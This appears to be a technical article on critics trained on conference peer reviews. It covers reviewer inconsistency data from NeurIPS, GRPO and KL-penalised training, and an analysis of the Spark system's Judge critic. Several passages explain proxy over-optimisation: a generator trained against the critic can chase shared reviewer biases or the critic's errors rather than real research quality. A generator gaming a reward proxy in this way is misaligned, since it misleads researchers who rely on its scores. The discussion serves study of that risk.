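# Critic models trained on peer reviews: how they score research ideas, how they steer language models, and how far they can be trusted

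## How peer reviews become a signal for a language model

In peer review, experts judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, a few of which post the experts' comments and scores online next to the papers. Researchers have trained models on these comments and scores since at least 2018. A critic is a model that judges research. It takes an idea or a paper and returns a score, a written review, or a choice between two candidates. A critic that writes a full review of a paper is an AI reviewer. Some AI reviewers were trained on published reviews, while others are general-purpose language models working from a prompt.

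Critics matter more now that language models also propose research ideas and write papers. These models, called generators, produce far more text than experts have time to read, so developers use critics to pick out the better ideas and papers or to train generators to score higher.

### How a conference reviews a paper

Two of the field's largest conferences, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), review papers in much the same way. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, and the organisers send it to several other researchers for review. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community. Each reviewer then writes a summary,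 a list of strong and weak points, questions for the authors, and a recommendation.

Reviewers give scores alongside their written comments. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ICLR paper typically gets three to five reviews. Each review has separate scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and the reviewer's own confidence, plus an overall rating, which is the review score itself. The allowed ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in 2026, so anyone pooling those years has to map one scale onto the other.

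NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the paper overall from 1 to 6. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, quality depends on technical soundness and well-supported claims, and significance depends on whether others are likely to use or build on the ideas.

Authors then post a reply, called the rebuttal, and reviewers may change their scores. Kargaran and colleagues compared ICLR scores before and after this stage. They found that 17% rose in 2024 and 23% in 2025, about 1% fell, and the rest did not change. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the whole exchange and writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair checks these recommendations for consistency. Scores alone don't determine the decision. NeurIPS tells its area chairs to give the comments more weight than the scores, and lets them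 overrule unanimous reviewers if they justify it as thoroughly as a full review would.

### The public record and its gaps

Both conferences run this procedure through OpenReview, a website that stores each submission with its reviews, rebuttals, meta-review and decision. The NeurIPS Foundation, in *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025), called it the backbone of peer review for NeurIPS and many other conferences. ICLR uses it most openly. Under its rules for authors, everyone can read the reviews once released, and rejected and withdrawn papers stay on the site. The text is stored in labelled fields, a program can download it in bulk, and the licence permits reuse with credit.

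Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, counted over 36,000 ICLR submissions with their discussions between 2017 and 2025. They value this record because, unlike crowd-sourced ratings, it contains experts' reviews of real submissions and the decisions on them. They also worry about it because the number of submissions has outgrown the supply of experienced reviewers, and newcomers who learn by imitation may pass on bad habits. For the 2026 round alone, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions, 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, 5,355 acceptances and 8,408 rejections.

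OpenReview displays only the latest version of each review, so the visible score is normally the one after rebuttal, but the paper a developer downloads to train a critic may be the first draft. The ICLR 2026 scores are an exception. During the discussion period someone scraped and leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, reports of threats and collusion followed, and ICLR reset every score to its value before the rebuttal. Critics trained on recent reviews may also be learning partly from text that other language models wrote. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 estimate that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at top AI conferences.

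*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public dataset. It contains 14,700 paper drafts with accept or reject labels, and 10,700 reviews covering about 3,000 of them. Most of the reviews came from NeurIPS (then NIPS), which released them for accepted papers only. To find rejected papers, the team searched arXiv, a server where researchers post drafts. They labelled 8,887 drafts "probably-rejected" because they had been posted close to a conference deadline and none of the target venues had accepted them. The team had the real decisions for 427 papers submitted to ICLR 2017. They trained simple classifiers to predict these decisions from the papers' vocabulary and from features such as title length or the presence of "deep" and "neural" in the abstract. The best classifier got 65.3% of decisions right, against 57.6% for always answering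 "reject".

Rejected papers are still hard to find outside ICLR. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in. Few do: Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists 5,275 accepted papers and 251 rejected. A critic could be right on 95% of these papers by always answering "accept", without being of any use. In language processing, the main constraint is consent. ACL Rolling Review's *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR* set out a scheme under which reviewers and authors must all agree before a review enters the public dataset. *NLPeer* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022), created because clearly licensed review data was so scarce, contains some 5,000 papers and 11,000 reviews from five venues. Kang and colleagues expected volunteered reviews to be better than average,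 which would bias the data.

Nearly all of these reviews come from machine learning and language processing, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a critic's verdict on a chemistry proposal would be based on little relevant data. A bigger problem for judging ideas is that reviewers score finished papers. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers fault low-rated ICLR papers for their writing, experiments and methods. A one-paragraph idea has no experiments and hardly any writing to fault, so much of what lowered scores in the training data is absent.

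### One submission, four training examples

In an invented example, paper A proposes to speed up the training of image classifiers by skipping pictures that the network already labels correctly. One reviewer likes the saving in computing time and gives it a 6. Another wants a test on a larger dataset and gives it a 5. The third points out that an older method does almost the same thing and gives it a 3. The mean score is 4.67, and the conference rejects the paper. Paper B, on the same topic in the same year, gets 8, 6 and 6, and the conference accepts it.

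| Kind of example | What the model receives | What it should return |
|---|---|---|
| Text to review | Paper A | A reviewer's comments, such as "an older method does almost the same thing" |
| Text to score | Paper A | 4.67 |
| Text to decision | Paper A | Reject |
| Preference pair | Papers A and B | B preferred, A dispreferred |

A written review is the richest of these signals because it contains reasons. It is also the messiest, because paper A received three sets of reasons and nothing marks which one led to its rejection. The mean score is compact but hides disagreement, such as one reviewer giving a 6 and another a 3. The decision is only one bit, but it reflects the area chair's reading of the whole exchange. A preference pair records only which of two papers was judged better, which helps when the scoring scale changes between years. It works best when both papers share a topic and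 a year, because otherwise the model may just learn which topics were popular.

### Training the critic

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned language from a large body of text and continues its training on pairs of inputs and outputs. With paper A as the input *x* and a human review as the output *y*, training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss

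$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token the human reviewer wrote. Wu and colleagues explain that models are usually fine-tuned this way because prompting alone tends to produce generic and overly positive reviews. They add that fine-tuning mainly teaches conventions of style and structure. A fine-tuned critic can therefore pick up a reviewer's style well before it learns to reason about a paper as a reviewer would.

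To predict scores, the developer can have the model write the number as text, or replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, trained to minimise the squared error. If the model predicts 5.5 for paper A, the squared error is (5.5 − 4.67)², or about 0.69. To predict decisions, the model outputs a probability of acceptance.

Preference pairs need a different loss. The critic gives each paper a number *r*, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference into a probability that B is the better paper:

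$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}.$$

If *r* is 1.2 for B and 0.4 for A, the probability is 0.69, and training pushes it towards 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so the values of *r* have no fixed zero point and are not review scores.

A critic becomes a reward model when developers use its score as the reward for training a generator. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) notes that reward models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Two conference submissions almost never answer the same question, so a pair like A and B is a looser comparison than the method was built for.

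### Ways to steer a generator

Filtering is the mildest use of a critic. For example, the generator writes 200 ideas, the critic scores them, and the developer discards those that score under 5. Best-of-n is stricter. The generator writes *n* candidates for the same prompt, and the developer keeps only the one with the highest score. Selection is mild with four candidates, but the highest scorer of a thousand is an extreme case. It may be an unusually good idea, or the critic may have overrated it by an unusually large amount.

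A critic can also steer the generator during decoding, while the text is being written. The generator produces several continuations of a partial idea, the critic scores them, and the program raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones before generation continues. This lets the critic influence the result at many points, but it must score fragments after being trained on complete papers.

None of these methods changes the generator's weights. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, between searching and sampling at the time of use and changing the model's weights. They caution that ideas found by search are only as correct as the evaluation signal allows. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The generator writes text, the critic scores it, and training adjusts the weights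 so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Afterwards the generator can run without the critic, but it still tends to produce what the critic scored highly, whether or not those scores were deserved.

### Group-relative rewards and the KL penalty

One widely used reinforcement-learning method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the generator writes a group of candidates, and the reward model scores every one. The method then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the candidate did against the rest of its group:

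$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four ideas receive rewards of 3, 4, 6 and 7. The mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.58. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. Training makes the wording of the two ideas with positive advantages more probable and the wording of the other two less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from a large change in these probabilities. Because advantages are relative to the group, an idea with a reward of 6 would have a negative advantage in a group with a mean of 8.

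Older methods such as PPO train an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Confusingly, reinforcement-learning researchers also call this network a critic. GRPO uses less memory because it replaces the network with the group's mean reward, but it still needs a source of rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose answers receive similar rewards, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Four ideas with rewards of 5.8, 5.9, 6.1 and 6.2 get exactly the same advantages as the four above. This can be a problem when the critic is trained on reviews, because a spread of 0.4 points may well be noise, and the formula treats it the same as a spread of 4.

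GRPO also adds a KL penalty to the loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same generator before reinforcement learning began:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_o \pi(o) \log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)},$$

where π(*o*) is the trained generator's probability of writing text *o* and π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model's. Say the reference model opened its ideas in one of two ways, each half the time, and the trained generator now picks one opening 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Training multiplies this by a constant, β, and counts the result against the generator. With a small β the generator can chase reward almost freely, and with a large one its writing stays close to where it started. The penalty limits distance only. If the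 critic rewards the wrong thing, the generator still drifts towards it, just more slowly.

### Agreement and validity

A critic's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and they work fairly well until a school starts teaching to the test. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so hard that it keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls. Critics trained on reviews rely on two proxies, since the critic's score stands in for a review score, which stands in for the worth of the research.

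A critic can be tested for agreement with reviewers and for validity, which is whether a higher score means better research. Agreement is fairly easy to test. The developer keeps some papers out of the training data and compares the critic's scores with the ones reviewers gave, bearing in mind that reviewers often disagree among themselves. Testing validity takes evidence from outside the reviews, such as whether a proof holds or whether an idea improves results when someone carries it out. The PeerRead classifiers had some agreement but no obvious claim to validity, because they beat the baseline by using vocabulary and title length, and a title's length has no bearing on whether the result is true.

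In explaining their policies for 2027, ICLR's chairs distinguish correctness from significance. Correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, while significance is subjective and a paper's true impact often becomes clear only after years. Review scores may not capture correctness well. On NeurIPS's five-point confidence scale, a reviewer who picks 3, "fairly confident", states that they did not check the mathematics carefully, and only a reviewer who picks the top level states that they did. Kang and colleagues compared the overall recommendation with each aspect score in 275 volunteered reviews from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The correlation was 0.59 for substance (the amount of work), 0.42 for clarity, 0.08 for originality and 0.01 for soundness. The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small and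 comes from one conference. But if the pattern holds at all widely, a critic could match reviewers perfectly and still prefer a long, clear paper to a correct one.

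## How consistent human reviewers are

A critic's agreement with reviewers means little unless we know how well reviewers agree with each other. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly divided the reviewers into two committees. Each committee reviewed all 170 papers with its own area chairs, and authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. A different committee would therefore have rejected about half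 of the accepted papers. Because the sample is small, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee could keep anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of accepted papers.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the larger repeat of this experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021 they chose 10% of submissions at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split the reviewers into two committees. Each committee reviewed its own copy of the paper without knowing that a second existed. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out. This means that just over half of their 401 acceptances went to papers the other committee rejected.

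| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Differing decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Differing decisions if both committees drew lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Both pairs of committees agreed more often than a lottery would have, though not by a wide margin, and there is no sign that reviewing became less consistent as the conference grew more than fivefold. The 2021 rate may slightly understate disagreement, because it counts as agreement the 118 of 882 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that the rate is 26.6% without them. But some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who had scored their paper higher, which may have made the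 two decisions more likely to differ.

Many of the split decisions were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs about them, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair preferred the other's. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

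The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This matters for best-of-n selection, where a developer wants the critic to find the single best candidate.

### Quality plus error

Cortes and Lawrence explain these results by splitting each score into three parts: a part common to everyone who reviews the paper, the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, these parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After adjusting for generosity or harshness, about half of the variation in a score comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

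A simpler model has only two parts. The score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is

$$s_{ij} = q_i + e_{ij},$$

where *q* is the paper's quality and *e* is the reviewer's error. Errors average zero and are independent of quality and of each other. The reliability of a single score is the share of its variance that comes from quality:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

It is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers of the same paper. Averaging *k* reviewers leaves the quality term alone and divides the error variance by *k*, because independent errors partly cancel. Replacing σ²ₑ with σ²ₑ/*k* and rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

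$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) estimates a single-reviewer reliability of 0.327 from 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. With four reviewers, the formula gives (4 × 0.327) / (1 + 3 × 0.327), or 0.66. Eight reviewers would raise reliability only to 0.80, and reaching 0.9 would take 19 reviewers per paper. The NeurIPS experiments allow a rough check, since the correlation between two committees' mean scores is also an estimate of *R*ₖ. Huang used the 2021 correlation to solve the formula for single-reviewer reliability and got 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three.

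### What noisy labels do to a critic

Even a critic that knew every paper's *q* exactly would not match the reviewers' mean score perfectly, because averaging leaves some error that nobody could predict. The highest correlation any critic can expect is the square root of *R*ₖ, which is about 0.81 for ICLR 2025. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore about three-quarters of the maximum.

The ceiling depends on which papers are in the test. Huang and Zhou also built a set of 232 papers with scores spread far more evenly from very low to very high, and its ceiling was 0.95. Terrible papers are easy to tell from excellent ones, so a critic will look better on such a set than on an ordinary batch of submissions.

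Uncertainty in accept or reject labels also limits how accurately anyone can predict them. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that when labels are only 60% certain, the expected accuracy of any classifier, human or machine, is also about 60%, and experts become hard to distinguish from non-experts. The 23% disagreement rate at NeurIPS 2021 implies that even someone who knew each paper's exact chance of acceptance could predict one committee's decisions with at most about 87% accuracy, compared with 77% for always predicting "reject".

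A critic can still match reviewers' scores better than another reviewer would. During training, the reviewers' random errors largely cancel out, so the model mostly learns what their scores have in common. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated annotators who gave noisy yes-or-no labels. Two annotators matched each other with an F1 score of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match), while a model trained on 1,000 of their labels matched them with a score of 0.67. The model lost this advantage when the annotators relied heavily on information it lacked. A critic that reads only abstracts, or can't follow a proof, may be in that position.

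To match a single reviewer in the ICLR data, a critic's scores would have to correlate with *q* at √0.327, or 0.57. A reviewer at that level should correlate with the mean of three other reviewers at about 0.44, and Huang and Zhou measured 0.445. A critic whose scores correlated with *q* at 0.7 would beat the reviewer on the same test, at about 0.54. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained a small model as an early critic, using titles and abstracts. On 200 ICLR 2024 papers it reached 0.33, against 0.41 for one human reviewer.

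A critic can predict scores with less error than a human reviewer even if it can't distinguish good papers from bad ones. With the same reliability of 0.327, a program that gave every paper the conference's average score would have an expected squared error about 40% lower than a reviewer's when predicting the mean of three other reviewers' scores, because a single reviewer's score carries its own random error in full. A critic compared with individual reviewers on prediction error, as CycleReviewer was (it reads whole papers), should therefore also have a lower error than this program.

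### Errors that reviewers share

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that every reviewer adds a point to papers with many experiments, whether or not the experiments are informative. The model then needs another term:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij},$$

where *b* is a bias that all reviewers of paper *i* have in common. Averaging four reviewers halves the typical size of the random error, but the extra point stays. It would still be there with four hundred reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula can't reveal the problem, because it works from agreement alone and counts *b* as quality.

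Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references they list. The committees' decisions would be perfectly consistent but have little to do with merit. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if some errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because consistent errors exclude the same kind of paper every time.

A critic trained on tens of thousands of reviews will lose most of the reviewers' individual quirks but keep the bias they share. More data of the same kind helps it predict the sum of quality (*q*) and shared bias (*b*), but doesn't help it separate the two. When a developer then optimises a generator against the critic, raising *b* by adding experiments may well be easier than raising *q*.

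Discussion can also make reviewers' errors more alike, because reviewers read each other's comments before settling on final scores. Huang cites a finding by Kargaran and colleagues that disagreement at ICLR falls by roughly 9–10% after the rebuttal. The 2014 experiment suggests that agreement within a committee overstates agreement between committees. If half of the variance in a single calibrated score were common to all reviewers, the mean scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.29. Huang found a similar gap after fitting a model to ICLR 2021 scores. Simulated committees of four correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.59 for real committees at NeurIPS, although differences between the two conferences may explain part of the gap.

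### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' review scores with their citation counts. Across the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between mean review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, most of which had appeared at other venues, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers identified poor papers well but were bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

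The result for accepted papers may be weak partly because their scores fall in a narrow range, which makes a trend hard to find. Still, later data also show weak correlations. Among accepted papers with at least one citation, Hoepner and colleagues found correlations between 0.12 and 0.19 for ICLR from 2018 to 2023, and about 0.1 or slightly less for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023.

Huang and Zhou report a much stronger correlation for ICLR 2025, at 0.57 overall, 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones. Their sample has only 126 papers, drawn from the set they chose to cover the scoring scale, and it excludes uncited papers. The wide spread of scores probably explains much of the difference, so the weaker correlations are a better guide to an ordinary pool of accepted papers.

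Hoepner and colleagues note that citations depend on a topic's popularity and the author's network, so a low correlation between review scores and citations doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. It still suggests that a critic trained on review scores will be more useful for discarding weak candidates than for ranking strong ones.

### Reviews written by language models

Another problem with using recent reviews as training data is that many appear to be AI-generated. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran an AI-text detector from Pangram, a company that sells such tools, on the reviews of ICLR 2026. The detector classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.

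Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but false positives are unlikely to explain it. On reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector never labeled a fully human review as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would be fewer than 80 of the ICLR reviews. It is less certain whether a model mostly wrote a review or only polished a human's.

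These reviews differ from human ones in ways that a critic would learn. Emi found that they were longer and gave higher scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that they were also slightly more similar to each other across different papers. The difference was much larger when the team had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers. One stock question from Claude appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores.

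A critic fine-tuned on the text of all these reviews would learn to ask the stock questions too. The training loss adds up over tokens, so longer reviews have more influence, and the AI-written fifth of the reviews would supply more than a fifth of the training signal. When a critic is trained on scores, the damage depends on how many AI reviews a paper receives. If a fourth reviewer had pasted in a model's score of 7 for paper A, the invented paper with scores of 6, 5 and 3, its mean would have risen from 4.67 to 5.25. Models tend to err in the same direction, so such errors don't cancel across papers, and the critic would learn the models' preferences along with the reviewers'.

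AI scores also seem to predict the final decision less well than human scores do. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had both. The mean human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and the mean AI score did so 71% of the time. Averaging may explain some of the gap, since most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones.

Test data contaminated by AI-written reviews would hide the harm. A critic built on a language model may score ideas similarly to the models that wrote some of the labels, so its measured agreement with reviewers could rise even as its agreement with human experts fell. Developers can train and test on reviews from before late 2022, though they would miss newer topics, or remove the reviews that a detector flags. Removing only the fully AI-generated reviews would still leave the many that a model helped to write.

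## Spark: turning reviews of papers into reviews of ideas

Conference reviewers judge finished papers, but a critic of research ideas has to judge each idea before anyone has run an experiment. In *SPARK*, Sanyal, Schapiro and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by rewriting the reviews. Their system, Spark, proposes ideas for AI research and filters them with a critic called Judge, which they trained on, by their count, 600,000 OpenReview reviews.

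Spark starts from a user's research question. A retrieval program searches for related papers and refines its queries until it has enough material, such as five relevant passages from several sources. A language model then takes an open problem and some concepts from those papers and writes a short plan, a title and an abstract. Judge reads only the title and abstract. In the paper's example, the problem is that language models are inconsistent, and the idea is to have them look up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) as they reason.

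### Why review scores mix ideas with results

A dull idea that beats every earlier method may get an 8, while a clever one that barely works gets a 4. If *q* is again the quality of a paper, it has one part that comes from the idea and another that comes from the execution and results:

$$q_i = u_i + v_i.$$

A critic that reads only the idea can estimate *u*, but it has to guess *v*. If the two parts are independent and vary equally, even a critic that knew the exact worth of every idea would produce scores that correlate with ICLR's mean scores at only about 0.57, which is the ceiling of 0.81 multiplied by √0.5. A critic could raise this correlation by picking up hints about *v*, such as a claim of high accuracy in the abstract, but this wouldn't make it a better judge of ideas.

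Without such hints, a critic trained on these scores learns *u* plus the average *v* of papers with similar ideas. Researchers seldom submit ideas that failed, so the critic can't learn how often a promising kind of idea fails. Its predictions would be useful forecasts if the papers were a fair sample of everything researchers had tried.

### Rewriting the abstracts and reviews

Sanyal and colleagues first tried pairing full papers with their reviews, but this mixed judgements of the concept with judgements of its implementation and results. They switched to abstracts, but these often include the paper's best results. The team therefore had DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, rewrite each abstract as an "idea abstract" that keeps the problem, the approach and the claim to novelty, and omits implementation details and results. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote each review as an "idea review"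 that comments only on the concept.

For the invented paper A, which speeds up training by skipping pictures that the network already labels correctly, the rewriting might look like this:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Networks waste much of their training time on pictures they already label correctly. We introduce a new rule for skipping these pictures. It cuts training time by 38% and costs only 0.2 points of accuracy. | Networks waste much of their training time on pictures they already label correctly. We introduce a new rule for skipping these pictures. |
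| Review | Skipping easy pictures is a sensible way to save time, and 38% is a large saving. However, accuracy on rare classes drops by 6 points, and the authors test only one small dataset. | Skipping easy pictures is a sensible way to save time. However, the network may neglect rare classes, and the rule may not work on larger datasets. |

The rewritten review contains no numbers but still depends on them. The reviewer learned about the rare classes from the results and might never have thought of the problem otherwise. The reviewer may also have called the idea "sensible" partly because of the 38%, and might have called it naive if it had saved no time. DeepSeek-V3 can delete the numbers, but it can't work out what the reviewer would have thought without seeing them. A direct test would compare the rewritten reviews with reviews by experts who read the idea abstracts without knowing the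 papers, but Sanyal and colleagues don't report one.

Some of this leakage is useful. The warning about rare classes is correct, and a critic that learned to raise it for similar ideas would have learned something from an experiment. Scores are a bigger problem because a reviewer's 5 for paper A reflects the experiments as well as the idea, and the number can't be rewritten to separate them. The Spark paper doesn't explain whether idea reviews keep their original scores. Keeping them would let experimental results influence the critic, but without them it would have no number to learn from. Another option is to train separate reward models for qualities such as novelty.

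Rewriting may also make the reviews too positive. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers fault low-rated ICLR papers mostly for their writing, experiments and methods, so cutting the comments on execution removes many of the reasons for rejection. This works against the purpose of Judge, which the team built because ordinary language models are too agreeable to criticise early proposals. Some reviews contain little except complaints about experiments, and from these DeepSeek-V3 has to produce either a nearly empty review or an objection the reviewer never raised.

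*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a later benchmark, also uses a language model to turn ICLR submissions into short ideas, but it guards against invented material of this kind. It keeps 3,535 of 6,410 papers, those whose reviewers largely agreed, and checks whether each argument in the model-written novelty assessments is supported by the idea or by related work. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) doesn't use reviews. Its novelty judge assesses an idea built from the paper's title and abstract, which excludes the reviewers' knowledge of the results but also their expertise.

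DeepSeek-V3's habits may also have contaminated Judge, since two of Judge's four training tasks use text DeepSeek-V3 wrote. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that an AI reviewer gave more middling ratings when its training data contained more AI-written reviews. Where the human reviewer had given a 3, the AI reviewer's share of 5s and 6s rose from 54.7% to 68.5%, and exact matches fell from 36.0% to 21.8%. Spark's rewritten reviews start from human opinions, so the effect on Judge should be weaker.

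Removing implementation details also makes the ideas vaguer. In *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), an automated evaluation of generated ideas, some ideas scored as highly novel only because they were too vague to overlap with earlier work. Judge might make the same mistake, because the reviewers it learned from had read the full papers and had no reason to complain about details missing only from the rewritten abstract.

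### Four mappings, two of them backwards

Judge learned four tasks at once, each with its own prompt and input format:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Original abstract | Original review |
| Idea abstract | Idea review |
| Original review | Original abstract |
| Idea review | Idea abstract |

Training minimised the usual fine-tuning loss, summed over examples of all four tasks. This rewarded Judge for predicting the words of a review, even if the review was wrong.

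The team trained two versions, one based on the language model Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and one on Qwen-72B, which has about 72 billion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, and training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 256, *B* and *A* together hold about 2 million.

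It is doubtful that the backward tasks give the model the deeper understanding of how ideas and criticism relate that Sanyal and colleagues expect. Paper A has three reviews, with scores of 6, 5 and 3, and in the backward task the model should produce the same abstract from each. The verdict therefore does little to help it predict the abstract. The reviewer's summary of the paper helps far more, and the model can do well by paraphrasing it. This may still teach it which features of a paper reviewers tend to mention. Training a second critic on the forward tasks alone would show whether the backward ones help, but Sanyal and colleagues report no such comparison.

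A backward mapping, from review to idea, would make more sense in a generator, where a developer could supply a glowing review and ask for an idea to match. Spark doesn't use Judge this way.

### One pass through the filter

Judge writes several reviews of each idea. A separate language model then reads the idea and the reviews, explains its reasoning, and returns "accept" or "reject" with a utility between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the first two reviews of the knowledge-graph idea are favourable and the third questions its novelty. The model rejects the idea with a utility of 0.35. The paper doesn't define utility, so there is no way to check whether 0.35 is right.

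Several reviews from Judge are less informative than the same number from different people. They all come from the same weights, so combining them reduces sampling noise but not any bias Judge has. Only the generator uses the retrieval program, so Judge has to rely on its training to recognize when an older method does almost the same thing as a proposed idea. It can't recognize overlap with work published after that training.

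A separate model, not Judge, makes the final decision. The paper describes no training for this model, although OpenReview has many real decisions it could learn from. If it is an ordinary prompted model, it may have the agreeableness that Judge was meant to avoid.

Later experiments suggest that such verdicts depend heavily on the set-up. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) had language models pick the more novel of two ideas, one from a stronger Claude model and one from a weaker one. Each change to the prompt reversed between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, a Gemini judge and a GPT judge agreed on the best of eight idea-generating systems, but when the researchers varied the language model inside one of these systems, each judge ranked a model from its own family first. Neither experiment tested accept or reject decisions, but Spark's decision model could easily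 have similar problems.

The filter runs once per idea and sends no feedback to the generator. Sanyal and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest feeding the reviews back so that the generator can improve its ideas. With a single pass, Spark discards a good idea that has one fixable flaw, but it also prevents the generator from adapting to Judge's mistakes.

A single pass also limits how far the filter can shift the output. If it accepts a fraction *p* of ideas, each accepted idea becomes 1/*p* times as common as before, and the KL divergence from the generator's original output is

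$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln \frac{1}{p}.$$

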